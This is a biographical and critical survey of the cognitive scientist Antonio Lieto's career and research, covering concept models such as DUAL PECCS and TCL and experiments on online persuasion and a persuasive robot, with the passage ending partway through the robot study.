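# Antonio Lieto: career and work in cognitive science and artificial intelligence

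## Education, university posts, offices and awards

Antonio Lieto is an Italian cognitive scientist and computer scientist. Since October 2023 he has been associate professor of computer science at the University of Salerno, where he leads the Cognition, Interaction and Intelligent Technologies Laboratory (CIIT Lab). He is also a research associate in Palermo at ICAR-CNR, the Institute for High Performance Computing and Networking of Italy's National Research Council. Most of his work is on how people use concepts to sort things into kinds, combine ideas and draw everyday conclusions, and how a program might do the same. He has also run experiments on persuasion and on people's responses to robots, and has written at length on when an artificial system can serve as an explanation of the human mind. Lieto reports having written more than 100 papers, in addition to the book *Cognitive Design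 for Artificial Minds* (2021).

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, philosophers, biologists, engineers and computer scientists. Researchers on its computational side write their theories as programs, run them, and compare the output with what people do. Some of these programs are cognitive architectures, which model the fixed structure of the mind (memory, perception, reasoning) and serve many tasks, while an ordinary cognitive model serves one. The best known is ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. ACT-R has one memory for facts and another for if-then rules. At each step, the program compares the rules with the few items in its short-term buffers and carries out one matching rule. A rule can trigger the retrieval of a fact from memory, which is faster if the model has used that fact often or recently, as it is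 for people. Researchers can therefore compare the program's response times and mistakes with those of volunteers on the same task.

Lieto's career also involves ontologies and large language models. In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a domain and their relations, which a program can reason over. For example, given that every penguin is a bird and that every bird lays eggs, the program infers that penguins lay eggs. A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next word. Its developers usually then train it further to follow instructions. Lieto began with ontologies, years before language models were good enough for people to ask whether they think as humans do.

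### The doctorate, and what came before it

Lieto received his doctorate at Salerno in 2012, in logic and knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with storing knowledge in a form that a program can reason with. Marcello Frixione supervised his thesis on "non classical" concepts in formal ontologies, roughly those that have typical members but no strict definition. *Ontologies, Disorders and Prototypes* (2016), which the two later wrote with Cristina Amoretti and Greta Adamo, addresses the same problem in medicine. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, many medical concepts resist definition by necessary and sufficient conditions, and the Web Ontology Language, a standard tool for writing ontologies, cannot represent them.

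Lieto made his first research visit abroad in June 2008, well before he received the degree. Tsvi Kuflik, who later became a co-author, hosted him in the department of information systems at the University of Haifa.

Lieto regularly takes part in philosophers' discussions, and much of his writing is about what counts as an explanation, but it is unclear whether he studied philosophy as an undergraduate. The only degree on his PhilPeople profile is his doctorate from Salerno, and the biography on his own site lists no earlier degree. His areas of specialisation on PhilPeople are epistemology, philosophy of mind, logic and the philosophy of logic, and the philosophy of cognitive science. He has reviewed papers for the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science* and the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*. In April 2014 he spoke in the neurophilosophy seminar at the University of Milan, at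 the invitation of a member of its philosophy department, and since 2015 he has belonged to an interdepartmental centre for logic, language and cognition.

### Turin, and the way back to Salerno

Lieto joined the computer science department at the University of Turin in May 2012 and stayed for eleven years. He was a postdoctoral fellow there until February 2018. In September 2016 he also became an adjunct professor, a post that Italian universities fill by contract to cover particular courses.

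From March 2018 to September 2023 he was a *ricercatore a tempo determinato*, a fixed-term researcher. A university reform of 2010 had created two grades of this post, and English-language profiles tend to call both "assistant professor", which hides a large difference between them. Type A (RTD-A) is a three-year contract that the university can extend by two years, with no promise of anything afterwards. Type B (RTD-B) is the tenure track. It lasts three years, and a holder who has the national qualification for associate professor, which a commission of professors grants after examining a candidate's publications, goes through an assessment in the last of them. If that goes well, the university promotes the researcher to a permanent associate professorship, one grade below full professor. (A later law replaced type B with a single tenure-track post, RTT. The University of Pisa's *Curriculum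 Vitae* of another computer scientist has the newer sequence: postdoc, RTD-A, then RTT, with the national qualification won along the way.)

Lieto held a type A contract and then a type B contract at Turin. He gives one span of dates for both, so the month of the change is uncertain. Two full three-year contracts would have lasted until early 2024, but he left in the autumn of 2023, so he seems to have moved to Salerno shortly before the Turin tenure track would have ended.

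The University of Salerno's *Antonio Lieto Curriculum* lists the same succession of ranks at Turin from 2012 to 2023, but without the months, which come from Lieto himself. Its wording is also close to that of his own site, as one would expect of a staff profile, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

Several of Lieto's longest collaborations began in Turin. With Daniele Radicioni and Valentina Rho he built DUAL PECCS, a program that categorises objects by resemblance as well as by definition. With Gian Luca Pozzato, a departmental colleague whom the University of Turin lists as an associate professor of computer science since 2015, he devised TCL, a logic for combining concepts. His other co-authors from these years include Rossana Damiano and Vincenzo Lombardo. Between 2019 and 2023 he also belonged to CIRMA, an interdepartmental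 centre for research on multimedia. In February 2013, less than a year into the fellowship, he was one of six people behind E-Lisir, a project that won 747,000 euros in a national competition on smart cities and social innovation.

Lieto's post at the University of Salerno is in computer science, but the university's *Premi per la ricerca* lists him in the department of political science and communication. The department suits his long-standing work on persuasive technology (software designed to change what users think or do).

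### Palermo, Moscow and a crowded 2016

ICAR-CNR dates Lieto's association with its research group in Palermo to February 2014, when he was a postdoc in northern Italy. He has kept it alongside his university employment through every change of post since. The group is now called "Cognitive Systems for Robotics". An older ICAR-CNR page, from his years as an assistant professor at Turin, also lists him in a "Cognitive Robotics and Social Sensing Lab".

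Lieto's connection with Palermo led him to work with Antonio Chella, professor of robotics at the city's university and a research associate of the institute, and with Agnese Augello, Ignazio Infantino, Giovanni Pilato and Filippo Vella. By 2016 he had published with Augello, Infantino, Pilato, Vella and Riccardo Rizzo on a cognitive architecture that produces artworks. Later studies with Palermo colleagues presented robots to human participants. Frixione may have been the original link, since he had written with Chella as early as 2000 on how a program can interpret a moving scene.

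Lieto's other foreign ties began in 2016. In April he lectured in Moscow at a school on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, at the invitation of Alexei Samsonovich, who worked at both George Mason University in Virginia and MEPhI, the National Research Nuclear University in Moscow. From May to July he was a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon, hosted by Christian Lebiere, one of the chief developers of ACT-R. In July he became a research associate and scientific consultant at MEPhI, a position he kept until December 2017. In August and September he was at Lund University in Sweden with the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. He remained a postdoc at Turin throughout, and started as an adjunct there in September.

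Lieto visited Pittsburgh and Lund for a single project, which explains his choice of hosts. He wanted to find out whether, and how far, an architecture like ACT-R could incorporate conceptual spaces and so capture aspects of human concept use that it otherwise handles only partly. In Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a concept is a region of a geometrical space whose dimensions are qualities such as size, hue or sweetness, and the distance between two points represents how different two things are. This gives a simple account of typicality, the fact that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for example, lies near the middle of the region for birds and a penguin near its edge. ACT-R stores its facts as symbols, which have no such distances between them.

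Lieto and Gärdenfors had both been invited speakers at a symposium on psychology and AI in Paphos, Cyprus, in September 2015, the earliest dated occasion on which they shared a programme. The American visit led to two joint papers in 2018. One, with Lebiere and Alessandro Oltramari, was on the limits of how cognitive architectures represent knowledge. The other, with Lebiere, William Kennedy, Niels Taatgen and others, was on a proposed common model of the mind. Lieto took mainly theory from Lund, and Gärdenfors is not in the list of co-authors on Lieto's site, though Lieto marks that list as incomplete.

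Other contacts from this period lasted. While in Sweden, Lieto spoke at Örebro University, hosted by Alessandro Saffiotti, and in October 2022 the university asked him back as the outside examiner of a doctoral thesis. In June 2021 John Laird of the University of Michigan invited him to an international symposium on cognitive architectures. Laird is the main developer of Soar, another long-lived cognitive architecture.

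The University of Salerno confirms the Moscow post, from 2016 to 2017, and the visits to Haifa, Carnegie Mellon and Lund. The hosts' names and the months come from Lieto's own website, where the short notices he wrote at the time of the 2016 visits match his later biography.

### Offices

Lieto has held office in both the Italian learned society for cognitive science and the one for AI. He won a seat on the scientific steering committee of the Italian Association of Cognitive Sciences (AISC) and then became its vice-president in November 2016, for a term beginning in 2017.

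Lieto's own site dates the post 2017 to 2022 in one place and 2017 to 2019 in another. The dates of the association's presidents help explain the difference. Paglieri's staff page at Sapienza University in Rome, *Fabio Paglieri*, dates his presidency 2017 to 2019. Maria Cristina Amoretti, Lieto's collaborator on medical ontologies, opened the association's December 2022 conference as president, according to the programme (AISC 2022). *Gustavo Cevolani*, a contributor's note in the philosophy journal Argumenta, lists Cevolani as president for 2023 to 2025. If presidents serve three years, as these dates suggest, 2017 to 2019 is one term and 2017 to 2022 is two.

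Lieto was very probably vice-president from 2017 to 2022, rather than for the shorter period given on his own site. Routledge's author page, *Antonio Lieto*, and the University of Salerno both give the longer dates. The older ICAR-CNR page is the most useful of these sources because it lists him as the current vice-president alongside a journal post he took up only in 2020. By that account, he was still in office after the first three years. The shorter date on his site looks like a leftover from an earlier version of the biography.

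The evidence for the first term is firmer. In their paper *Il Ruolo delle Scienze Cognitive nell’Intelligenza Artificiale del Futuro* (the role of the cognitive sciences in the AI of the future), from about 2019, Lieto and Paglieri identified themselves as vice-president and president of AISC, respectively. They wrote it partly to describe what the association was doing to bring its members back into contact with AI researchers.

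In their account, AI and cognitive science grew up together, then split from the mid-1980s into specialities with their own aims and measures of success. They credited the split with helping engineers build programs that could match or beat people at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Go, but thought it also discouraged work on the general question of what intelligent behaviour is in animals, people and machines. They argued for a reunion because the AI of the day struggled with tasks that people find easy, including common-sense reasoning, analogy, learning from a few examples and understanding stories. That argument is now much weaker, because large language models have since made great progress on several of these tasks with little help from cognitive science. They also asked how far one can design intelligent machines by borrowing the methods of people and animals, a question that doesn't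 depend on which system scores best.

Lieto organised the association's first joint event with the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AI*IA), a panel at the AI*IA conference in Bari in November 2017 titled "Can AI and Cognitive Science still live together happily ever after?" The speakers were Amedeo Cesta, Antonio Chella, Oliviero Stock and Giuseppe Trautteur. He joined AI*IA's elected scientific board in January 2024 and served for 2024 and 2025.

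Lieto founded the international workshop series "Artificial Intelligence and Cognition" (AIC) in 2013, a year after his doctorate, and AISC later sponsored it. The seventh workshop took place in Manchester in September 2019, and he edited its proceedings with the roboticist Angelo Cangelosi. In 2017 he and Mehul Bhatt, then at the University of Bremen, also ran a workshop on cognition and human-centred design at IJCAI, one of the main international AI conferences.

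Lieto is associate editor of *Cognitive Systems Research* and was deputy editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* from 2020 to 2023. He had published in both journals before becoming deputy editor of the second, where DUAL PECCS appeared in 2017. ICAR-CNR lists both editorial posts, but the dates of the deputy editorship come from Lieto. He has been a member of the technical committee for cognitive robotics of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, since 2015. He has also served on the programme committees that choose papers for the large AI conferences, and was a senior member of the committee for the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting in 2019 and 2023.

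### Honours

In 2018 Lieto received the Outstanding Research Award of the BICA Society, a US-based association that studies biologically inspired cognitive architectures. The diploma from the BICA Society (2018) is dated 24 August in Prague, where the society was holding its annual conference, and cites his work on "cognitively inspired artificial systems and cognitive architectures". Samsonovich, his host in Moscow two years before, signed it as the society's president. The award goes to people who have made "significant and lasting research contributions" to the field, according to the University of Salerno's *Premi per la ricerca*, a list of his research prizes. The university attributes the decision to the society's scientific committee, but the diploma is in the name of its board of directors.

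ICAR-CNR (2018) reported that Valeria Seidita and Umberto Maniscalco, both also connected with the institute, received the same award at the same conference, and that Chella received the society's James Albus medal. The institute was announcing its own people's successes, so at least three people received the award, and there may have been others. Lieto was already well known to the society, having served on its conference's programme committee every year from 2014 to 2018. The award is real recognition from specialists in cognitive architectures, a small community in which many members know one another.

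Lieto's other main distinction came in February 2020, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, appointed him a Distinguished Speaker. The University of Salerno lists the appointment under research prizes but describes the programme as outreach. ACM keeps a list of speakers from universities, companies and government whom its chapters and conferences can invite to give talks. It chooses them for their standing in their subjects, not for a particular piece of research. Lieto gave one such talk to a student chapter in March 2021, on the mental shortcuts behind common-sense reasoning and their use in AI.

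The 2018 joint IJCAI-ECAI conference named Lieto a distinguished member of its programme committee for his work as a reviewer.

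## Computer models of how people use concepts

### Definitions and typical cases

A standard ontology defines a concept by necessary and sufficient conditions. A triangle is a polygon with three sides. All such polygons are triangles and nothing else is, so a program can reason from the definition with certainty. Few everyday concepts can be defined this way. Flying is among the first things people mention about birds, but penguins don't fly, so a program with the strict rule "all birds fly" must either exclude penguins from the birds or contain a contradiction. The usual remedy is to leave flying out of the ontology, along with much else that people know about birds.

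In his doctoral thesis, *Non classical concept representation and reasoning in formal ontologies* (2012), Lieto asked whether one framework could hold both a concept's strict definition and its typical traits, using ordinary deduction for the definition and non-monotonic reasoning for the traits. In non-monotonic reasoning, a program draws a conclusion provisionally and gives it up if new facts count against it. He designed a layered framework to do this for the semantic web (web data in a form that programs can reason over) and tried it out on information retrieval. In *Representing Concepts in Formal Ontologies* (2012), Lieto and his supervisor, Frixione, assumed that a system that organises information more as people do may do better at such tasks.

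Definitions were also the standard account of human concepts until the mid-1970s, when the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments on typicality undermined it for everyday cases. Prototype theory, which grew out of her work, holds that people store a summary of a category's best instance, such as a list of weighted features. Exemplar theory holds that they store particular members they have met and compare new things with those. A penguin is far from the prototype of a bird, but anyone who remembers one penguin will easily recognise the next as a bird. Psychologists long treated the two theories as rivals, but from the late 1980s, experiments by Barbara Malt and others suggested that some people rely on exemplars, a few on prototypes, and many on both.

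Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces can represent both prototypes and exemplars, which is much of their appeal to Lieto. Each concept is a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. The prototype is the centre of the region, and an exemplar is a single point.

### DUAL PECCS

DUAL PECCS is a program that takes a short description, such as "the animal that eats bananas", and names what it describes. In *Dual PECCS* (2016), Lieto, Radicioni and Rho gave the program several representations of the same concept. For "tiger", it has a prototype (a feline with yellow fur, stripes and a tail), exemplars such as a white tiger, and an entry in an ontology that places tigers among the mammals and carnivores. They had presented an earlier version in *A Common-Sense Conceptual Categorization System* (2015).

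The design comes from Lieto's theory of "heterogeneous proxytypes". In 2002, the philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that when people think of a category, they bring into working memory a piece of long-term knowledge that stands in for it. Prinz had mainly prototypes in mind. In *A Computational Framework* (2014), Lieto allowed other kinds of stand-in, so a person may call up a prototype on one occasion and a remembered member of the category on another.

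The "dual" in DUAL PECCS refers to dual process theory, the view that people have a fast, automatic, associative way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one that follows rules. The system's fast process searches for resemblances in a conceptual space, and its slow process checks against the ontology.

The program stores its prototypes as numbers. The prototype for "lion" has three numbers for size, three for a beige colour, a savanna habitat with a humidity of 50% and a temperature of 40 degrees, and speeds of 10 km/h for walking and 40 km/h for running. The program converts a description to the same format and compares only the dimensions included in the description. It first looks for the nearest stored exemplar and chooses it if the distance is within a fixed threshold. Otherwise it also searches the prototypes and chooses the closest match overall, preferring the exemplar in a tie.

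The program then checks the result against the ontology. Lieto and his co-authors give the example of "the very big fish that eats plankton". The fast search returns "whale", a reasonable match for size and diet. The ontology classes whales as mammals, which rules them out as fish, so the program puts "whale" on a list of rejects and searches again. The next candidate, "whale shark", passes. The program outputs both, "whale" as the initial answer and "whale shark" as the checked one. If a set number of candidates fail, the program uses only what it can infer from the ontology.

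The program's ontology was OpenCyc, the open version of the Cyc knowledge base, with more than 230,000 concepts. The program's two halves store knowledge in unrelated formats, so the team linked them through WordNet, a lexical database that gives each sense of a word its own identifier. Automatic matching produced nearly 13,000 links. Many more concepts therefore had a definition than a usable place in the conceptual space, and the team acknowledged that the space needed substantial enrichment.

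Lieto and his colleagues also built DUAL PECCS into several cognitive architectures. ACT-R has no built-in division between fast and slow reasoning, so they added a new type of memory request for each. CLARION, developed by Ron Sun, already separates implicit from explicit knowledge, so they assigned the conceptual space to the implicit layer and the ontology to the explicit one. Lieto, Radicioni and colleagues (2016) added Soar and LIDA in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Conceptual Representation and Reasoning in Cognitive Systems*. DUAL PECCS fits all four architectures even though they embody different theories of the mind, which is a sign of its flexibility but also means that its success can't help anyone choose between them.

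#### The riddle test

The main test used 112 simple riddles that neuropsychologists, linguists and philosophers had written for a study of the brain. Half called for a prototype ("the big carnivore with yellow fur and black stripes") and half for an exemplar (the same description, but with white fur). The expected answers came from thirty volunteers, who named the concepts aloud, and from ten doctoral students and postdocs from the Turin computer science department. After a training session on particular exemplars, these ten also said which representation they had in mind.

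The program named the expected concept for 100 of the 112 riddles (89.3%) when the researchers encoded the descriptions by hand, and for 87 (77.7%) when it had to extract the features from the text. For 79 of the 100 concepts it got right with hand-encoded descriptions, it also picked the expected representation.

In the other 21 errors, the program chose an exemplar where people had a prototype in mind. For "the animal that eats bananas", people thought of a monkey in general, but the program retrieved the roloway monkey, a particular species. These errors came from the program's preference for exemplars, which the team had taken from experiments on people. Only 56 riddles called for a prototype, so this preference led to the wrong choice on more than a third of them.

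The 89.3% result shows that searching by resemblance and correcting the results with an ontology is enough to produce most of the answers people give. It doesn't show that people reach them that way, because a different mechanism could produce the same answers. The 21 errors are more instructive because they count against the specific claim that people favour a remembered individual whenever one fits. Lieto and his co-authors concluded that psychologists need a better account of how people choose when a description is very general.

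The test was easy in some respects. The team had designed the program's format for storing knowledge to suit these riddles, and the standard for choosing between prototype and exemplar depended on ten people. Preliminary results at the time also suggested that the program handled such descriptions better than Google, Bing and Wolfram Alpha. That comparison is now only of historical interest, since current language models solve riddles of this sort easily.

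Lieto later tried to bring in the "theory-theory", according to which people also categorise with small explanatory theories. A dog made to look like a raccoon is still a dog to most people, because they believe that something beneath the appearance makes it one. In *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (2019), Lieto proposed an algorithm called DELTA, in which such a theory can overrule a match with a prototype. DELTA was a design for extending DUAL PECCS, and he had not finished adding such theories to the system.

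### The knowledge missing from cognitive architectures

Another reason Lieto connected his program to architectures such as ACT-R and Soar was that they come with mechanisms for storing and retrieving knowledge but hardly any knowledge. Researchers add whatever a given experiment requires. Lieto (2015), in *Some Epistemological Problems with the Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, called the architectures "general structures without a general content" and argued that this weakens them as theories of the mind. People have to find the relevant fact among everything they know, so a model's success at finding it in a small, hand-picked set is poor evidence about how people do it.

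The MindEye project had tried to fill the gap by extending ACT-R with material from WordNet and two other resources. But its purpose was to recognise events in surveillance video, and its developers included only what they needed for that.

Lieto criticised the kind of knowledge in these models as well as its amount. Even a huge ontology contains mostly definitions, whereas people make everyday decisions largely with prototypes and exemplars. He developed both points with Lebiere and Oltramari after his stay in Pittsburgh. In *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Chella, Frixione and Lieto applied them to particular architectures. They argued that Soar uses a single structure for each concept and does not specify how a typical description and a definition of the same thing should interact. ACT-R can categorise by prototype or by exemplar, but the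 researcher has to choose which in advance.

Their remedy was to add conceptual spaces as a middle layer. In *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017), Lieto, Chella and Frixione presented them as a common language for symbols, neural networks and diagrams. For example, a researcher could interpret the units of certain neural networks as prototypes to see more clearly what the network does. Chella and his co-authors also suggested treating a changing object as a path through the space. A program could then extend the path while the object is out of view and recognise the object when it reappears.

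These proposals handle the variety of knowledge better than its amount. Chella and colleagues conceded that no knowledge base of conceptual spaces was comparable in size to the large ontologies. Language models have since acquired very broad knowledge from text without using these architectures. Lieto's point about evidence still applies to any architecture that researchers test on a small number of facts.

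### TCL and the pet fish problem

DUAL PECCS recognises concepts it already has, but people also create new concepts by combining old ones. Typicality causes logicians the most trouble when concepts are combined. In an ordinary logic, the meaning of a compound follows from the meanings of its parts, a property called compositionality. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that prototypes lack this property, and the standard example is the pet fish. A typical pet is furry and warm and a typical fish is greyish, but a goldfish, which is a typical pet fish, is none of these. Fuzzy logic allows degrees of membership, but its simplest form doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a combination the lower of the two degrees. A goldfish could therefore never be a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish.

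In *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination*, Lieto and Pozzato (2018) proposed typicality-based compositional logic (TCL) as a solution. TCL extends a description logic, the family of logics behind ontology languages, with statements about typical members. For example, 0.9 :: **T**(Fish) ⊑ Scaly expresses a 0.9 degree of belief that typical fish are scaly. The degree must be above 0.5 because a trait that one doubts would not count as typical. Strict statements, such as "all fish live in water", have no degree and allow no exceptions.

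Lieto and Pozzato worked through the pet fish with two different sets of degrees:

| Typical trait | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Fish are not affectionate | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Fish are greyish | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fish are scaly | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fish are not warm | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Pets live out of water | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Pets are affectionate | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Pets are warm | 0.8 | 0.95 |

They also had to say which concept is the head, meaning the dominant one, and which is the modifier. In "pet fish" the head is "fish". The last noun is usually the head, but there is no firm rule, and TCL leaves the choice to the user.

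The procedure first generates every possible selection of the seven traits. Each trait is either included or omitted, so there are 2⁷ = 128 selections, which Lieto and Pozzato call scenarios. To get a scenario's probability, they multiply the degrees of the traits it includes by one minus the degree of each trait it omits. This treats the traits as independent. With the first set of degrees, the scenario that includes all seven traits is the most probable, at 19.907%.

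That scenario is also impossible, since it makes a pet fish both warm and not warm. The procedure removes all such contradictory scenarios, along with every scenario in which pet fish live out of water, because a strict statement always overrides a typical one. It then considers the remaining scenarios from most to least probable.

The first four that remain have a probability of 0.138% each. Three of them take warmth or affection from pets where fish have the opposite trait, and the procedure discards them because the head (fish) takes priority over the modifier (pet) when their traits conflict. The fourth has all four typical traits of fish, and the procedure discards it as trivial because a new concept is supposed to be somewhat surprising rather than a copy of its head.

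The next four scenarios each have a probability of 0.092%. Again, three of them give pets priority over fish where their traits conflict. The fourth is the answer, in which a pet fish is scaly, not warm, not affectionate and no longer greyish. Its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 for the traits it keeps, times 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 for those it omits. The result is small, but it is used only to rank the scenarios.

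The procedure drops "greyish" because Lieto and Pozzato had given it the lowest degree of the fish traits. Once the procedure has rejected the full copy of "fish", it has to drop at least one fish trait, and dropping a trait of degree *p* multiplies the probability of the scenario by (1 − *p*)/*p*. That factor is about 0.67 for "greyish", 0.25 for "not warm" and 0.11 for "scaly", so dropping "greyish" reduces the probability least.

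The result depends on the degrees chosen. In the second set, "greyish" and "scaly" both have 0.8, and the procedure produces a tie, at 0.013%, between a pet fish that is scaly but not grey and one that is grey but not scaly. Lieto and Pozzato considered this acceptable because the right answer is among those selected. They did not specify how to obtain the degrees, but expected them to come from data about the domain.

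TCL answers part of Fodor's objection because it has explicit rules for combining two prototypes into one that can differ from both. But it doesn't derive that pet fish are typically red, as goldfish are, because redness isn't in the prototype of either "pet" or "fish". A user can add this to the result without causing a contradiction. TCL has mixed support as a theory of what people do. The priority of the head comes from psychological research on how people combine concepts. The listing of 128 scenarios comes from probabilistic logic, and the pet fish example gives no reason to think that people do something similar in their heads.

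TCL also marks a change of approach for Lieto, because it builds on a logic of typicality. In the DUAL PECCS paper, he and his co-authors had set such logics aside as too computationally demanding to be practical. Lieto and Pozzato called TCL "essentially inexpensive" because its worst case is in the same complexity class as that of the underlying description logic. In that class, however, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the knowledge base, and each further trait doubles the number of scenarios, though this hardly matters for two concepts with a few traits each.

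Lieto and Pozzato applied the same procedure to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They also used it to invent characters for stories and games, and to combine concepts that were already combinations.

### METCL and metaphor

Another of their examples was "stone lion", which is a lion only figuratively. METCL, a 2025 system that Lieto developed with Stefano Zoia and others, extends TCL to metaphor in general. It follows the psychologist Sam Glucksberg's view that a metaphor creates a new category on the spot. In "my lawyer is a shark", "shark" would stand for a category of ruthless things that includes both some lawyers and actual sharks. METCL builds such a category by combining prototypes. It takes the salient traits of the source concept (the shark) and reconciles them with the prototype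 of the target (the lawyer), so the new category can include ruthlessness and leave out fins.

The main alternative is structure-mapping theory, which holds that people understand an analogy by matching the relations within one domain to those within another. When an atom is compared to the solar system, for example, electrons correspond to planets and the nucleus to the sun, because in both cases the smaller things go round the larger one. The theory requires that each item have only one counterpart, that matching relations connect matching items, and that people prefer whole systems of relations to isolated matches. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) assesses METCL with Lieto's Minimal Cognitive Grid and concludes that it meets none of these constraints.

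The same paper attributes this to the design of METCL, which is not meant to map one domain onto another. Failing the constraints of a rival theory is not a defect for someone who accepts Glucksberg's view, but it does limit the metaphors that METCL can explain. A list of traits can represent ruthlessness, but comparing an atom with the solar system depends on how the parts are related. Zoia also argued for a broader account in *Meanings are like Onions* (2025), written with Cappa and Lippolis, which describes metaphorical meaning as having several levels of interpretation. If so, combining two prototypes could be only part of what a reader does.

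## Experiments with people, robots and language models

Alongside his models of concepts, Lieto began a separate line of work in 2013. He and his colleagues tried to change what people choose or believe, first with web pages and later with robots.

### Fallacies in online shops

Lieto uses "fallacy" to mean an argument that is logically invalid but still persuades people, such as "most people like this book, so it is worth reading". Lieto and Vernero (2013) proposed that some of the most common persuasion techniques on the web persuade in the same way. They did not regard such arguments as irrational, because an invalid shortcut can still be a useful guide. Fabiana Vernero, who was also in the Turin computer science department, co-authored several of Lieto's later studies.

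In *Influencing the Others' Minds*, Lieto and Vernero (2014) surveyed 175 shopping websites and 101 shopping apps. They treated certain features of a page as signs of certain fallacies:

| Fallacy | Typical feature | Websites | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent (misleading emphasis) | Prominent offers, hidden costs | 54.3% | 57% |
| Appeal to the majority | Best sellers, user ratings | 49.7% | 37% |
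| Audience agreement | Personalised recommendations | 36% | 21% |
| Appeal to authority | Celebrities praising products outside their field | 13.1% | 3% |
| Appeal to consequences | Simulations, such as trying on clothes virtually | 8.6% | 4% |
| None of these | | 13.1% | 16% |

The survey is good evidence that these features are common, but weaker evidence that shops rely on fallacies. Any shop with user ratings counted as appealing to the majority, even though a high rating from many buyers can be a fair reason to buy something.

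To test whether the techniques work, Lieto and Vernero built a fictional online bookshop with ten invented seafaring novels, all at the same price. They asked students and colleagues from their department to choose one while thinking aloud. Seven people saw a plain alphabetical list, and 19 saw a version that promoted four of the books. One was the "book of the month", in large type at the top of the page, and another was the shop's best seller. A third was "chosen for you", based on whether the participant preferred *Moby Dick* or a pirate novel by Emilio Salgari. The fourth carried praise from either the economist Mario Draghi or the racing driver Fernando Alonso.

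Nine of the 19 (47%) chose a promoted book. Five took the book of the month, three the personalised suggestion and one the book that Draghi recommended. Nobody took the best seller. Lieto and Vernero concluded that the techniques influence behaviour and that visual emphasis works best.

The numbers don't support much of this. Four of the ten books were promoted, so people choosing at random would pick one 40% of the time, and at least nine of the 19 would do so in about one experiment in three. The five choices of the book of the month are more striking, since chance would give about two. But with four promoted books, at least one would be chosen five or more times by luck in about one experiment in seven. Some people who chose the book of the month said it was the first they had noticed, so its position may have mattered more than its label.

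The participants' comments are better evidence. All seven people in the plain shop said they chose their book because the title appealed to them, while those who chose a promoted book said they did so because of the promotion. But people in the plain shop had no promotion to mention, and people don't always explain their choices accurately.

Lieto and Vernero were surprised that no one chose the best seller, and suggested that academics are critical of blockbusters or want to appear independent. Two participants said that other people's purchases were of no use to them. But if 19 people chose at random, none of them would pick a given book about 14% of the time, so the result may be due to chance.

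Lieto attributes the persuasive effects in this line of research to "system 1", the fast kind of thinking in the dual process theory behind DUAL PECCS. He argues that a program with a good purpose, such as encouraging healthy habits, could use these techniques to lead people gradually into a discussion where slower, deliberate reasoning takes over. The bookshop test cannot confirm the system 1 explanation, because it did not measure how quickly or carefully people decided.

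Some accounts of Lieto's work present a 2021 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, as confirmation of these findings. *Understanding and Defending Against Russia's Malign and Subversive Information Efforts in Europe* describes apparent attempts by Russia and its agents to use information to their advantage, and possible defences for the US military command in Europe and its partners. If propagandists also use fallacies, that fits the survey's description of the technique as widespread. But it is too strong to say the report confirms that fallacies change people's choices, because that would require comparing people who encounter the technique with people who don't.

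### A robot that argues about masks and vaccines

In *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R*, Augello, Città and colleagues (2021) moved from web pages to conversation. Their robot, InfoRob, talks with people about COVID-19 rules and vaccines. Agnese Augello and Lieto belonged to ICAR-CNR. Giuseppe Città and Manuel Gentile worked at another National Research Council institute in Palermo, the Institute for Educational Technology. Gentile and Lieto were also at the University of Turin.

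InfoRob has a set of needs, and whichever is unsatisfied determines what it says next. It first needs social contact, so it greets the user. It then needs information, so it asks what the user knows about the rules and whether they intend to follow them. It gives facts to those who know little. If someone still doesn't intend to wear a mask or get vaccinated, InfoRob needs to argue, and it picks at random from three techniques, which are appeal to the majority, appeal to authority and framing. Framing means wording a fact so that it favours one conclusion. For example, InfoRob describes going without a mask as an 80% higher risk of infection and a danger to family and friends.

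InfoRob then tells a story, asking the user to imagine being allergic to the material of the mask, which makes the rule impossible to follow. Its next step depends on its "ethical stance". Augello and her colleagues drew on virtue ethics, which focuses on an agent's character more than on rules or consequences, and chose open-mindedness as the virtue of a good arguer. If InfoRob is open-minded, it suggests keeping a distance and washing hands often as an alternative to the mask; otherwise it offers none. The program randomly decides at the start of each conversation whether InfoRob has this trait.

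InfoRob therefore doesn't work out which argument suits a listener or whether persuasion is legitimate in the circumstances. Augello and her colleagues left the question of legitimacy to later research. Random choice is useful in an experiment, though, because it makes the groups comparable.

ACT-R's main contribution is its way of retrieving knowledge. Each stored item *i* has an activation, and more active items are easier to retrieve:

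*Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ + e*

*Bᵢ* is the effect of recent and frequent use. The sum adds activation from each element *j* of the current goal, where *Wⱼ* is the element's weight and *Sⱼᵢ* is the strength of its association with the item. *e* is random noise. The team wanted this mechanism so that the conversation would not follow a fixed sequence. They used ACT-R as a ready-made design and did not compare InfoRob's behaviour with that of human speakers.

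Pandemic restrictions kept visitors out of the laboratory, so the 63 participants (40 women and 23 men, all native Italian speakers) talked to an on-screen avatar. The team recruited them through Facebook groups and WhatsApp contacts and deliberately approached opponents of vaccination, but only four participants disagreed with wearing masks and seven with getting vaccinated. InfoRob used its persuasive arguments only with these participants, so at most 11 people heard one of the three techniques.

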